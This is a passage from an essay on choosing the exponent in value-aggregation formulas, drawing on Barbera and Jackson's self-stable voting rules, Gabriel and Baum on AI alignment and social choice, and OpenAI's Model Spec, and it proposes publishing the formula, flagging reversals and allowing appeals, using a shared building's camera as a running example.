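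It is harder to agree on a rule when people can already guess which side they will be on. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, four members of a group of ten each have a 1% chance of wanting a change, and the other six each have a 99% chance. The four would like changes to need eight votes, and the six would like them to need four. A simple majority rule, which requires six votes, isn't stable because the six have enough votes to lower the quota. A quota of eight is stable because the six don't have enough votes to change it. A cautious minority can therefore preserve a rule that most members dislike. Barbera and Jackson say they are explaining which rules last, not which are best.

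Some groups have no stable quota. In another example, three of five members want changes to need two votes, one wants three and one wants four. If the quota is two, the two members who want a higher quota have enough votes to raise it to three. If it is three, the other three members can lower it to two, so the quota could go back and forth indefinitely.

A separate rule for amendments solves this problem. Barbera and Jackson prove that a constitution is always self-stable if it uses simple majorities for ordinary decisions and requires unanimity to change that rule. An amendment rule that is too weak can make a constitution unstable. California used to require a two-thirds majority for certain votes on school bonds and taxes, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, voters lowered it to 55% with 53.4% of the vote, which wouldn't have been enough under the new rule.

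Requiring unanimity to change p would freeze whatever value was chosen first. In the building, raising p moves the consensus away from the four, and lowering p moves it away from the fifth, so someone would always object. This makes the first choice even more important. Barbera and Jackson point out that one could add a rule for changing the amendment rule, then another for changing that one. Wherever the chain stops, people have to accept the last rule for some reason other than its having won a vote.

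The philosopher Iason Gabriel looks for such a reason in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a 2020 article that Lera-Leri and colleagues draw on. Gabriel argues that the task of AI alignment is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and that this doesn't have to wait for philosophers to discover the true moral theory. The article considers three sources for these principles: values that people already share, such as human rights; a choice behind a veil of ignorance; and methods of social choice, such as voting.

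Human rights can remove some questions from the merging, so that no value of p could take away a couple's right to raise their children. A veil of ignorance suits the choice of p because it stops people from favouring their own side. Social choice can then settle the remaining disagreements. A person who loses under a rule chosen this way has less reason to think that someone chose it to disadvantage them, though this doesn't prove that any p is correct.

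A legislature could fix the rule in law, which would also stop officials from adjusting p in each case. But lawmakers should be careful about requiring a single value, because p = 10, for example, would protect a lone dissenter much less in a large town than in a building with five residents.

A limit on distance would be more consistent. The law could require organisers to minimise the total distance while keeping everyone within 0.5 of the consensus, which is always possible for a single pair of values. Lawmakers would still have to decide which disagreements the limit covered, since one about decoration doesn't need the same protection as one about medical care.

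### What designers still decide

The designer still has influence even if p is chosen fairly. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum argues that people who build an AI system around society's views must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't settle these questions by consulting society's views alone, because finding out what society thinks already requires answers to them.

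The exponent belongs to the third kind, but the other two can matter just as much. In the European data at p = 2, religiosity came first when all countries had equal weight, but permissiveness narrowly came first when they were weighted by population. A designer could let the public choose p and still determine the result by choosing the weights or the survey questions.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, handles conflict differently. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 2026 version is organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A chain of command determines which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. The company sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them,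 and users direct the model's work subject to both.

A chain of command settles conflicts by rank, as a landlord might overrule a building manager, who overrules the residents. It doesn't merge values and doesn't correspond to any p. It also can't settle a dispute between two residents, or between two groups of users who want opposite default behaviour, because neither side outranks the other. Someone at the company has to choose the default, so the company is in the same position as the official.

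OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. In those situations, whatever balance a model strikes between different people's values comes from its training and is much harder to inspect than an exponent.

Worked examples could make that balance easier to see. But Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. This is a fair criticism of a document meant to make the company's choices public. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the aim as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". To help shape a default, people need to know which group's values take priority when two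 groups want incompatible things.

### Publishing, flagging and appeals

Whoever sets p can make the choice easier to check, first by publishing the whole formula. The same p can give opposite results depending on the details, so stakeholders need to know the weights, whether the exponent applies to the weights, how the organiser measured distance, and how the software breaks ties.

If residents know p before they submit their grades, they can work out how much to exaggerate whenever p is above 1. If they learn it only afterwards, they may suspect that the organiser chose it to suit the results. An organiser could avoid both problems by giving a sealed copy of the formula to someone independent before collecting the grades, then publishing it with the results. People might still exaggerate, but they would have to guess how much it would help.

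The organiser should also report the result at several exponents. The settings 1, 2 and infinity are a sensible minimum, since Salas-Molina and colleagues found that these have the clearest meanings. Where a norm reverses, the report should give the exponent at which it happens and show how far small changes in the data would move that point. For the building, it might look like this:

| Change in the data | Exponent above which the camera goes off |
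|---|---|
| None | 5.8 |
| Another resident joins the four at 0.2 | 6.6 |
| One of the four moves out | 4.8 |
| The fifth resident says 1 instead of 0.9 | 3.7 |
| The fifth resident says 0.8 instead of 0.9 | None |

If a norm comes out the same at every exponent, the group doesn't need to agree on p to adopt it. If the result reverses at some exponents, the organiser should flag it and find out why people disagree before using the formula to decide. The residents might discover that they can restrict access to the footage, or that the camera would do little to prevent burglaries.

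If the reported settings include p = infinity, one person with an extreme grade can cause a flag. This is much less troubling than letting that person determine the consensus, because the others only have to listen when a norm is flagged. In a large population, however, almost every norm might be flagged. The organiser could then require a minimum number of objectors for a full discussion, as long as they set that number in advance.

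Flags won't catch every problem, because the grades don't measure harm. A resident whose abusive former partner might get the footage could have the same grade as the majority. People therefore need a way to appeal however close they are to the consensus, and someone other than the person who set p should hear the appeal. The appeal should be about what the norm does to the person, and individuals within a larger stakeholder, such as a same-sex couple in Georgia, should be able to make one.

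Appeals should also remain possible after the norm takes effect. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and concludes that alignment is an ongoing process that includes balancing different groups' conflicting demands. The building's residents could review the camera after a year, when they would know how many burglaries it had helped to solve and who had asked to see the recordings.
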